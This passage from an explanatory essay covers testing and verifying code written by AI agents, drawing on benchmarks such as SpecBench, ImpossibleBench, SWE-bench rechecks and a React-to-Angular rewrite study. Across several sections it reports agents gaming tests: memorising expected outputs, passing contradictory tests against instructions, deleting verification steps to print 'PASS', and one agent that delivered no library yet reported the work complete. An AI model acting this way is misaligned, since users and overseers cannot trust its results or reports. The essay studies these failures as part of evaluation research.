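Others see less reason to wait for a complete specification, because a partial one is enough to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus agree, and mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 formalize one of Anthropic's software kits, which produced 16 sets of fixes. They object only to treating such a run as proof that the code is correct, since nobody had checked the model's version of the code or its specification.

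A partial specification can also grow as agents review the code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system in which an agent that considers a piece of code safe must write the conditions behind that judgement as assertions in the code. A fuzzer then tries to break those assertions instead of waiting for a crash. If one breaks, either the code or the agent's belief about it was wrong. Assertions that the fuzzer doesn't break stay in the project for the next reviewer. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than the best earlier tools.

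Checking more properties also produces more reports for somebody to read. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), a testing researcher who filed over 500 bug reports in a month, wonders whether bugs that billions of people have never run into were important. An outside tester can show that a program breaks a property, but the maintainer usually knows better whether anyone depends on that property.

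In a program made of parts, checking a part's callers can reveal some mistakes in its contract. If a postcondition is too weak for a caller, the caller's proof fails, as the proof of `layout` did with the weak contract for `isqrt`. If a precondition is impossible to satisfy, the verifier reports an error at any reachable call. Engineers can therefore start with a modest contract and add what the callers need. Nothing else in the program calls the outermost function, so a person has to read its contract and decide whether it says what they meant.

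## What do passing tests show when an AI writes and maintains the code?

Few companies have formal contracts for their code, but most have tests. If a coding agent changes a company's invoice program overnight, the main evidence that the change is right is that the tests still pass. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely wrong code is to pass, which depends on how the agent arrived at the code.

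Suppose correct code always passes the tests and wrong code passes 2% of the time. On an easy task, where half of an agent's attempts are correct, an attempt that passes is correct 98% of the time. On a hard task, where only one attempt in 100 is correct, the figure is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.34, or 34%.

An agent that gets one attempt at the hard task will pass the tests about 3% of the time, so its user will usually find out that the task was too hard. With 100 attempts, the agent has a 95% chance of passing at least once. The user will then usually see passing tests on both easy and hard tasks, although about two thirds of the passing code for hard tasks is wrong.

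This calculation treats the attempts as random. A real agent reads the error message and revises its code to pass the failed test, without necessarily fixing the underlying fault. Developers also train models by rewarding code that passes tests. Both practices make wrong code more likely to pass.

### Visible and hidden tests

One way to measure the problem is to let an agent work with one set of tests and then score it on another. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent could see tests that checked one feature at a time, and was then scored on hidden tests that combined those features without adding new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups in separate queries, while a hidden test would do all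 three in one query.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added. Under Weyuker's axiom of anticomposition, tests that are adequate for each part of a program may not be adequate for the whole. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for larger programs, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap never exceeded 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some tasks over 25,000 lines.

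In one case, searching for code that passed more tests made the result worse. An agent building a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden tests. The search program then selected a later attempt that had memorised the expected outputs of the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures were more like the one in the database example.

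Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That seems too broad, since the term normally means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, probably because the agents found the combinations hard. They also scored a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled almost all valid programs correctly but accepted invalid ones, such as a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs, so this gap came from an omission in the tests.

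### Tests that contradict the task

A passing test doesn't normally show whether an agent did the task or only satisfied the test. To tell the two apart, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by disregarding these instructions.

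GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects with one altered value each. On a version that paired a correct test with a contradictory one, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with one altered value.

The wording of the instructions affected how often models passed. On single-file problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The strictest prompt lowered the pass rate of OpenAI's o3 only to 33%.

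These rates don't measure cheating in everyday work, where tests and descriptions seldom contradict each other so directly. The models are also more than a year old. But instructions alone still don't seem to solve the problem. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up existing software sometimes made up a substitute for a missing component. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The study's samples were small.

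### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Most published scores for coding agents come from benchmarks built on ordinary repairs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads an issue and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so they had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix.

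Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked patches from three agents that SWE-bench had accepted as correct. When they ran each project's complete tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then generated new tests to compare the patches with the human fixes, and 29.6% behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this they estimate that 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong.

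In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. One issue involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests tried only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that fail if somebody sets the password to a number.

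Stronger tests can also reject good code. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details of the human fix that other correct fixes might lack, and they corrected those tests before the final count. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, which can make scores too high, and others enforce requirements missing from the task description, which can make scores too low.

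Maintainers may also reject a patch that behaves correctly. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

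Some rejected patches did not solve the issue or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of patches rejected may be lower today.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

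An agent that changes the invoice program often writes new tests too. Suppose the rule is to pay invoices of at most €10,000, and the agent misreads this as "less than €10,000". It writes code that holds an invoice for exactly €10,000 and a test that expects "hold" for that amount. The test passes because it is based on the same misreading as the code.

People working separately also make the same mistakes, so adding a second author may not solve the problem. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to build very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

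Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before they ran it on a million more inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

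This can happen even if the students did not copy from one another. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

Language models have more in common than students do, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were not programming tasks, but the 25 patches that mishandled numeric passwords suggest that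 models also make correlated errors in code. But some of the agents that wrote those patches may have used the same model, and the issue itself may have led them all to the same mistake.

Having another company's model write the tests therefore probably helps less than the model's separate origin suggests. Changing where the expected answers come from helps more. If an accountant states what should happen to an invoice for exactly €10,000, a test using that answer will expose the misreading, whichever model wrote the code.

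### Do the tests notice a deliberate mistake?

The coverage studies used mutants, copies of a program with one small deliberate error, to compare sets of tests. Mutation testing uses mutants to find what a set of tests misses. If a tool changes "at most €10,000" to "less than €10,000" in a correct rule checker and every test still passes, then no test checks an invoice for exactly €10,000. A person or an AI model can then write the missing test.

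Meta has used this method to guide AI-written tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Harman et al., 2025) describes a system in which a language model introduces faults of a kind engineers worry about, here privacy breaches, and then writes tests for the faults that existing tests miss. The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes in Meta's Android apps. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

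Mutants also accounted for much of the improvement in SWE-ABS. New AI-written tests exposed wrong patches for 190 of the 500 issues without further guidance. Directing the model to lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and directing it to mutants, in this case plausible but wrong patches that still passed, raised it to 251. This fits the 2020 experiment with real Java faults.

However, mutation testing can't expose a misreading that the code and the test share. In the example where the model wrote both, the code wrongly uses "less than €10,000" and the test expects "hold" at exactly that amount. If a mutation tool changes the condition to "at most", the test fails and the tool records a success, even though the mutant is the correct program. Mutation testing shows whether the tests would detect a change in the code's behavior, but someone still has to check separately whether that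 behavior is correct.

### Checking a rewrite against the old program

When an agent rewrites or translates an existing program, the old version can supply the expected outputs. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) used language models to translate 30 small scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code for parallel processors. An automatic check accepted a translation if it compiled, ran without returning an error code and did not print a failure message.

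A language model then checked 999 translations, using the original program and the translation's output. The automatic check had accepted about 700 of them, and the model flagged 117 of those, or one in six, as faulty. Of the 117, 31 were placeholders, such as one that only filled its output with zeros. Another 28 computed wrong numbers, and 25 skipped the verification step, for example by removing the comparison against reference results and printing "PASS".

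The count is an estimate because the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also written about a third of the translations. But it points to a weakness in the automatic check. Many of these scientific programs check their own results, so the agent was translating those checks along with the rest of the code and could break both. Comparing the old and new programs' numerical results on the same inputs, with some tolerance for rounding, would not depend on the translated checks.

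*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, reports a much closer comparison. Two agents had to rewrite an interactive data table from React as a reusable library in Angular, a different framework for building web pages. The researchers compared the result with the original in 222 tests, which ran on a demonstration page because a table's behaviour can be observed only when a page displays it.

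Agents that never saw the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, though not how the tests worked. Eleven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 12, the demonstration page contained its own code for features such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library and reported that the work was complete.

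Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, they switched off the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 tests of resizing still passed. In another, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. This is mutation testing applied to a whole module, on the principle that tests that pass without the module are not testing it.

The failure was common but avoidable. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 222 tests with a page that made full use of the library in four of its six runs, including all three in which the prompt warned against treating the tests as the goal. In five of GPT-5.5's six runs, spanning both prompts, the page relied on its own code for at least three of the four features examined. In some of these runs the library had its own version that the page never used, and in others it had none. The comparison with the old table was accurate throughout,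 but it covered only what the page did, not the division into parts that the researchers had also asked for.

### Does the code get worse with each change?

A badly organised program may work today and cause trouble only when somebody has to change it. Researchers can observe this only by following one code base through many changes. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. Agents started from the older version and had up to 20 rounds to try to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second changed the code to meet them.

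Each round's score compares the number of passing tests with the number that passed at the start. If 40 tests passed at the start and 100 should pass in the end, code that passes 70 scores (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.5. If the agents' changes leave only 30 passing, the score is (30 − 40) / 40, or −0.25. The final score is an average that can give later rounds more weight, so early shortcuts that make later work harder lower the score.

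Chen and colleagues also counted regressions, tests that passed before a change and failed after it. Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided regressions entirely in more than half. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. Regressions became more common over time for 12 of the 20 models, which is too small a majority to show a clear trend.

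The benchmark also compared the structure of AI-written and human code for problems the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the human developers on a tool that checks conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which takes into account how many branches the code has. This suggests that tests can pass while the code becomes harder to work with, although the index is only a rough guide to how hard people would find the code to change.

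*SlopCodeBench* (2026) addresses decay more directly by making agents extend their own earlier code as the specification grows. In most runs, the code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions.

An experiment with people had a more reassuring result. Borg and colleagues had some of 151 professional developers write code with AI help, then had other developers extend it without AI. According to Alenezi's *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the second group took about as long and did about as well as developers who extended code written without AI. In that experiment, a professional was in charge of the code from the start, whereas the agents in SWE-CI worked alone for up to 20 rounds.

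### Callers and proofs after a change

Regression tests only protect behaviour that somebody thought to test. Callers may depend on much more. For example, the invoice program's language model came to rely on two spaces between table columns. Reviewers often catch such dependencies. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, added a feature that worked but changed a public format. A reviewer pointed out that this would break existing programs and suggested an optional parameter instead.

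*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review comments of this kind into 303 repair tasks. Each task has one test for the repair and another for the reviewer's requirement, which the agent also receives in writing. The four models tested produced 644 repairs that worked, but 221 of those, about a third, broke the reviewer's requirement. Written instructions often fail to enforce such requirements, so a project needs tests for them as well.

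Proofs react differently to change. Suppose an agent rewrites `isqrt` to count down instead of up:

```
r = n
while r*r > n:
    r = r - 1
return r
```

This version meets the same contract, but the old proof fails because its invariant, r\*r ≤ n, is false at the start when, for example, n and r are both 10. The proof now needs the other half of the postcondition, n < (r+1)\*(r+1), as its invariant. A regression test would have passed unchanged.

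The proof of `layout` is unaffected, as with any replacement that meets the contract. The agent can repair the proof of `isqrt` in any way the verifier accepts, but it should not be free to edit the contract, for the same reason it should not be free to edit the tests. It could also make the new code verify by weakening the postcondition to r ≥ 0. The proof of `layout` would then fail and expose the change, but if a function's callers have no proofs, a weakened contract would not be caught this way.

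### Which practices does the evidence support?

The evidence is strongest for keeping some tests away from the agent. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced the rate of illegitimate passes almost to zero. Part of this drop is automatic, because a model can't guess the arbitrary wrong answer that a hidden test expects. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on ordinary tasks, since the models could no longer learn from failures. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored the scores and stopped the models that cheated mainly by editing tests.

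Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop can also help. When Zhong and colleagues let models report a faulty task and end the session, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In the invoice program, an agent could use such a report to ask whether an invoice for exactly €10,000 should be paid.

Hidden tests have to cover combinations of features, or they will miss the faults that SpecBench exposed. They also stop being hidden once developers pass the failures back to the agent. A team could use one set for daily feedback and another to decide whether to release, and write new tests for the second set whenever it reveals a fault.

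Tests should be based on the specification, and preferably written by someone who didn't write the code. The evidence for this is less direct, because Knight and Leveson's results show that separate authors share some mistakes, and none of the benchmarks here measured how many more faults an independent test writer would find. If an old program or another trusted reference exists, and people want the same behaviour, tests can compare outputs against it and nobody has to write the expected answers.

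The case for small modules is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In SpecBench, agents had smaller gaps on smaller programs, though Zhao and colleagues did not have them build the same program in large and small pieces. Small modules do make it practical to check more inputs and to replace a part that fails. Their interfaces need to stay fixed, or a replacement can break its callers.

An interface can also be specified too strictly. Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had a Claude model delegate coding tasks to smaller models and rejected any result that changed the required parameter names. In 36 cases, the smaller model's only fault was removing an underscore from the start of a name. When Jain ran the hidden tests on those 36 anyway, 19 passed. The code was in TypeScript, where callers pass arguments by position, so the new names would not have affected them.

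## Can a trained model be tested as a unit?

A unit test for the language model in the invoice program could work much like one for the rule checker, by putting in an invoice and comparing the result with the expected answer. But a pass would mean less because, unlike the rule checker's specification, the model's one-sentence instruction doesn't determine the answer for every invoice.

The rule checker also gives the same answer every time, while the model may read an invoice correctly on Monday and confuse the tax with the total on the same invoice on Tuesday. Developers can turn down the randomness in a model's word choice, but *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that answers can still vary. Some outputs are also neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. If the company has the model write to suppliers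 whose invoices are on hold, an e-mail might give the right reason and the wrong date, or be accurate but rude.

### Waiting for specifications

In December 2024, Stoica and colleagues argued that a lack of clear specifications prevents engineers from building with language models the way they build cars or databases, from parts that different teams make, test, repair and replace. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes the task, from a solution specification, which lets somebody check a result. "What is the longest river in the world?" has only a statement specification, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" has neither, because the means of transport is missing and the places could be Venice, California, and Paris, Texas.

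Nobody can work out what a system of several models should do without statement specifications. A system that lacks solution specifications can't safely act alone, because a person has to check its outputs. Repairs are also difficult. An engineer who gets a wrong total can reword the prompt and try again, but Stoica and colleagues compare this to debugging a huge program by changing a few lines and hoping for the best. They also ask whether anyone can predict what happens to an application when a new model replaces the old one, a prediction that the contract made possible for `isqrt`.

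A fixed output format supplies only a small part of the missing specification, because a total in the right format can still be wrong. A strict format can even cause an error. If a supplier sends a delivery note without prices and the format requires three amounts, the model has to make them up. The engineer can allow "no total found" as an answer, but then has to test whether the model gives it when it should.

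Stoica and colleagues accept the objection that most software has no full specification either. Testing common inputs can be enough for text editors, chat programs and even databases, because a crash usually does little harm and a restart fixes it. A specification can also describe random behaviour exactly, as in their example of a queue with random arrivals. If an average of 8 customers an hour arrive and the clerk can serve 10, standard queueing theory gives an average time from arrival to departure of 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. An engineer can check that average even though nobody can predict how long one customer will take.

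Later practice at companies supports parts of both positions. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 other systems in pilot or regular use. These systems did useful work without complete specifications, so builders evidently don't have to wait for them. But 16 of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of steps in advance, and 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. People did the checking that a solution specification would otherwise make possible. Replacing models was also a problem, as Stoica and colleagues had feared. Upgrades could break workflows built around an older model's behavior, so some teams had to keep the old model running beside the new one.

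### How much do 300 passes prove?

Even if nobody can specify the right answer to every invoice, the company can specify a failure rate, such as "wrong on fewer than 1% of invoices". To test this, an engineer might draw n invoices at random from those the company receives and have an accountant check the model's answers. Suppose they are all correct. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

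(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 invoices the bound is 1%. A model that fails on 1% of invoices would pass all 300 about one time in twenty, so 300 passes support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The earlier calculation by Hamlet and colleagues got 46,000 runs from the same formula at 99% confidence, where the 3 becomes 4.6.

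This kind of testing takes more work as models improve. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 invoices, the accountant would have to check 30,000 answers and find no mistakes.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 invoices come from ten suppliers, each with its own layout, and the model either can or can't read a given layout. The engineer then has closer to ten trials than 300. A model that fails on a quarter of all layouts would pass all ten about 6% of the time. Running one invoice 300 times measures only how often the model fails on that invoice. As with the parser and the scanned invoices, the bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test.

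Small samples are a particular problem when an engineer changes the prompt or the model. Suppose the old version read 95 of 100 invoices correctly and the new one read 90 of a different 100. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance about 28% of the time. With about 430 invoices for each version, the engineer would have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 95% to 90%.

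Some test tools now do these calculations. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes one, agentrial, that runs an agent several times, reports a confidence interval and tests whether a change in the pass rate could be due to chance. AgentAssay's own method can also stop early once the results are clear enough, which saves money because every run uses tokens.

### Tests that don't need the right answer

All of this still requires an accountant. A metamorphic test avoids some of that work by checking that a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. If the engineer swaps two lines on an invoice, the total should stay the same. If the engineer adds an item for €50 plus €10 tax and updates the printed sums, the total should go up by €60. Nobody needs to know the original total, so a program can run both tests on thousands of invoices.

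*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which combines such tests with ordinary ones for language software. Its users list the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation or names, and write three types of test for each. The first type uses simple examples with known answers, such as "The food was not good", which is negative. Invariance tests make a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. Directional tests make a change that should push the answer a certain way, so adding "I hated it" to a review shouldn't make its rating more positive.

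The models of 2020 were far weaker than today's, so their particular failures matter less now than how CheckList helped testers. In a small study, practitioners who used it wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. Accuracy on a large sample can hide a weakness in one ability, because few of the examples may depend on it. If only one invoice in 200 contains a credit note, a model that misreads every credit note can still score 99.5%.

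But metamorphic tests check consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A model that always returns €100 passes every invariance test. One that always leaves out the delivery charge still passes the test that adds a €50 item. The engineer also has to be sure that the change shouldn't affect the output. Swapping two lines is harmless on most invoices, but not if one of them is "10% off the item above".

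### Models as graders

An exact comparison is useless for the e-mails to suppliers. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) found that a text-matching tool gave the same verdicts every time, but that these meant little for open-ended answers. Many developers therefore ask another language model to score the output against a list of criteria.

Graders also make errors. In the same comparison, the scores of the least stable grading model varied about two and a half times as much from run to run as those of the most stable one. The study recommends using graders to find patterns over many cases and to compare versions, and relying less on any single verdict. Averaging scores reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias, such as a preference for long e-mails. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a grader may approve the tested model's misreading.

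*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports how well graders judged task completion on one agent's live traffic. The grading model was right 66.7% of the time when it called a task complete, and it recognised 53.8% of the completed tasks. Human reviewers recognised 73.1% of the completed tasks but were right only 51.3% of the time when they called a task complete. A combined review did better than either on both measures. It recognised 76.9% of the completed tasks and was right 71.4% of the time when it called a task complete, though more than a quarter of those verdicts were still wrong. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the size of the combined review's advantage is uncertain.

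An imperfect grader weakens the bound given by the 3/n rule. Suppose the grader detects only half of the bad e-mails and passes all 300 that it checks. The 1% bound then applies only to failures it can detect, and the bound on all failures is 2%. This correction requires knowing what fraction of failures the grader misses, which has to be measured on a sample of outputs that people have checked carefully.

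Graders can also lack evidence. A grader that sees only the e-mail can't tell whether the invoice was on hold. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys graders that gather their own evidence before they decide, for instance by looking up the invoice. Sometimes an ordinary program can do the checking. It is much easier to check whether an agent issued a refund than whether it explained the refund well. *AgenTest* (2026) uses a company's business rules as the specification for a customer-service agent. In the tests that used its default way of talking to the agent, 85% of the checks were fixed rules about which tools the agent called and what changed in the database. Of the bugs reported by AgenTest's combination of rules and model judgement, 82.6% were real, compared with at most 46.5% for the alternatives.

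### Equal scores, different models

Any `isqrt` function that meets the strong contract can replace any other. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why two models that pass all of these tests equally often aren't necessarily interchangeable.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports tests on dozens of copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. Their accuracy varied far more on pixelated versions of the images. Similarly, models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had close scores on ordinary test photographs, but their scores spread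 out on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues use a simple epidemic model to illustrate the problem. Early on, many combinations of how fast a disease spreads and how long people stay infectious fit the case numbers equally well but predict very different peaks. The forecast therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, such as where the fitting procedure started. A neural network has far more adjustable numbers, and its training data leaves many more of them undetermined.

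A score on held-out data is a weak contract, in the sense used in the earlier proofs, because many different functions satisfy it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use, such as testing on photographs from each camera a clinic owns. These tests strengthen the contract, but only for differences somebody thought to test.

The networks in the study were small by today's standards, and copies of larger ones trained on more varied data may differ less from each other. A company that rents a language model can't retrain it to check. But it faces a similar question whenever the provider releases a new version, because the new version can score higher on average and still read the company's invoices differently from the old one.

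### Testing the program that does the training

The code that trains a network is ordinary software, and engineers can test parts of it separately. *Mock Deep Testing* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2025) divides such a program into data preparation and model design. In the paper's example, a network predicts the price of used trucks from seven features, including age and fuel type. Training fails because its error measure turns into "not a number". Running the whole program doesn't show whether the cause is a blank cell in the data or too high a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

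To separate the two, Manke and colleagues write down what each stage needs to know about the other. The data side states the number of features, the type of data and the task (here, predicting a number). The model side states the kind of network and the task. From these short interfaces, their tool KUnit builds two mocks:

- A mock model replaces the real one when KUnit tests the prepared data. It is a tiny network with one hidden layer, and if it can't learn from the data, the data probably has a fault.
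- Mock data replaces the real data when KUnit tests the model design. It is artificial, clean and already scaled, with ten examples per feature for a task like the truck prices. If the model can't learn from that, its design is probably at fault.

Manke and colleagues tried KUnit on 50 faulty programs, mostly from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It found 63 of 74 known issues, including 10 of the 12 in data preparation and 53 of the 62 in model design. Almost half of the issues it found were unsuitable functions in the network's last layer. It did worse on problems that appear only as training proceeds, finding three of nine cases where the error jumped around or fell too slowly. In a separate study, 36 people used KUnit. They fixed all 25 data issues it reported and 38 of the 42 model issues, and dismissed the other four as false alarms. Debugging took an average of 12 minutes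 with KUnit and 15 with an existing tool that monitors the whole program during training.

Manke and colleagues cite Parnas as an inspiration but make each major step a module, the kind of division Parnas criticised. This division works here because the two stages share only a few facts, which the interfaces list. However, the values in the data also matter: KUnit missed faults in three programs where a calculation went out of range only on the real data, and the existing tool caught two of them.

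KUnit was also not meant to show that a finished network gives good answers. Manke and colleagues left out problems such as overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, because nobody can detect them without the original data. For an invoice reader, these tests could catch a badly built last layer, but not that the trained network confuses deposits with totals.

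### What developers test

Developers who build on somebody else's language model usually test the code around it instead, replacing the model with a mock, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends. Hasan and colleagues examined the tests of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications. They found that over 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, which behave predictably, and less than 5% to the part where the model plans what to do. Prompts appeared in about 1% of the tests.

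That division of labour is partly sensible, since code with predictable results is easy to test and many failures are ordinary bugs. But a mock model doesn't change when the provider updates the real one. If the updated model starts returning the net price as the total, every test that uses the mock still passes.

Even the code around the model is less well tested than these proportions suggest. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the code in ten widely used agents whose behaviour depends on what the model returns. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the mutants. The share of mutants caught ranged from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable helpers for producing realistic fake answers and whole fake conversations.

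Within the agents, too, the tests were more thorough where interfaces were precise. Tool calls usually have a schema that lists the permitted actions and their arguments, and the tests fully covered 38% of the sampled decisions in the code for these calls. They fully covered only 14% of the decisions about what the agent should do next, which depend on everything that has happened so far. Xiong and colleagues then built a test generator that looks up what each component requires of the others. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown.

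Fewer projects test the model's own choices. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found conventional tests in 87% of 157 open-source agent projects, and evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks in about half. Only eight projects had tests for attacks such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. Companies may keep such tests private, so there may be more testing than public code shows.

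In interviews by Pan and colleagues covering company practice in 2025, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% used human review, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team with a model grader also had people check some of the outputs. Some teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal cases where the grader is confident but wrong.

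People can't always judge an output straight away either. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, and some of its mistakes become clear only when an approval is delayed or someone loses money.

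## Does a pipeline work if each of its trained parts works?

Suppose a pipeline has five trained stages, and each does its job on 99% of the invoices that pass through it. If the failures are independent, all five stages succeed on 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, of the invoices. If no two stages fail on the same invoice, the failures add up to 5%, and all five succeed on 95%. If all five fail on the same invoices, they all succeed on 99%. The pipeline's success rate is therefore between 95% and 99%, however the failures are related.

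Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the general form of these limits. For m stages with success rates p₁ to pₘ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ the smallest p

The range of possible success rates for the whole pipeline is narrow only if the stages are very reliable. If four stages each succeed 75% of the time and their failures are independent, the pipeline succeeds 32% of the time. Without independence, its success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

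These sums count the invoices on which every stage succeeds, which are not quite the same as the invoices the company handles correctly. A stage can fail without causing a wrong payment, because the rule checker may hold an invoice that the language model misread. A duplicate invoice can also pass through five successful stages and get paid twice.

### Which inputs does the 99% refer to?

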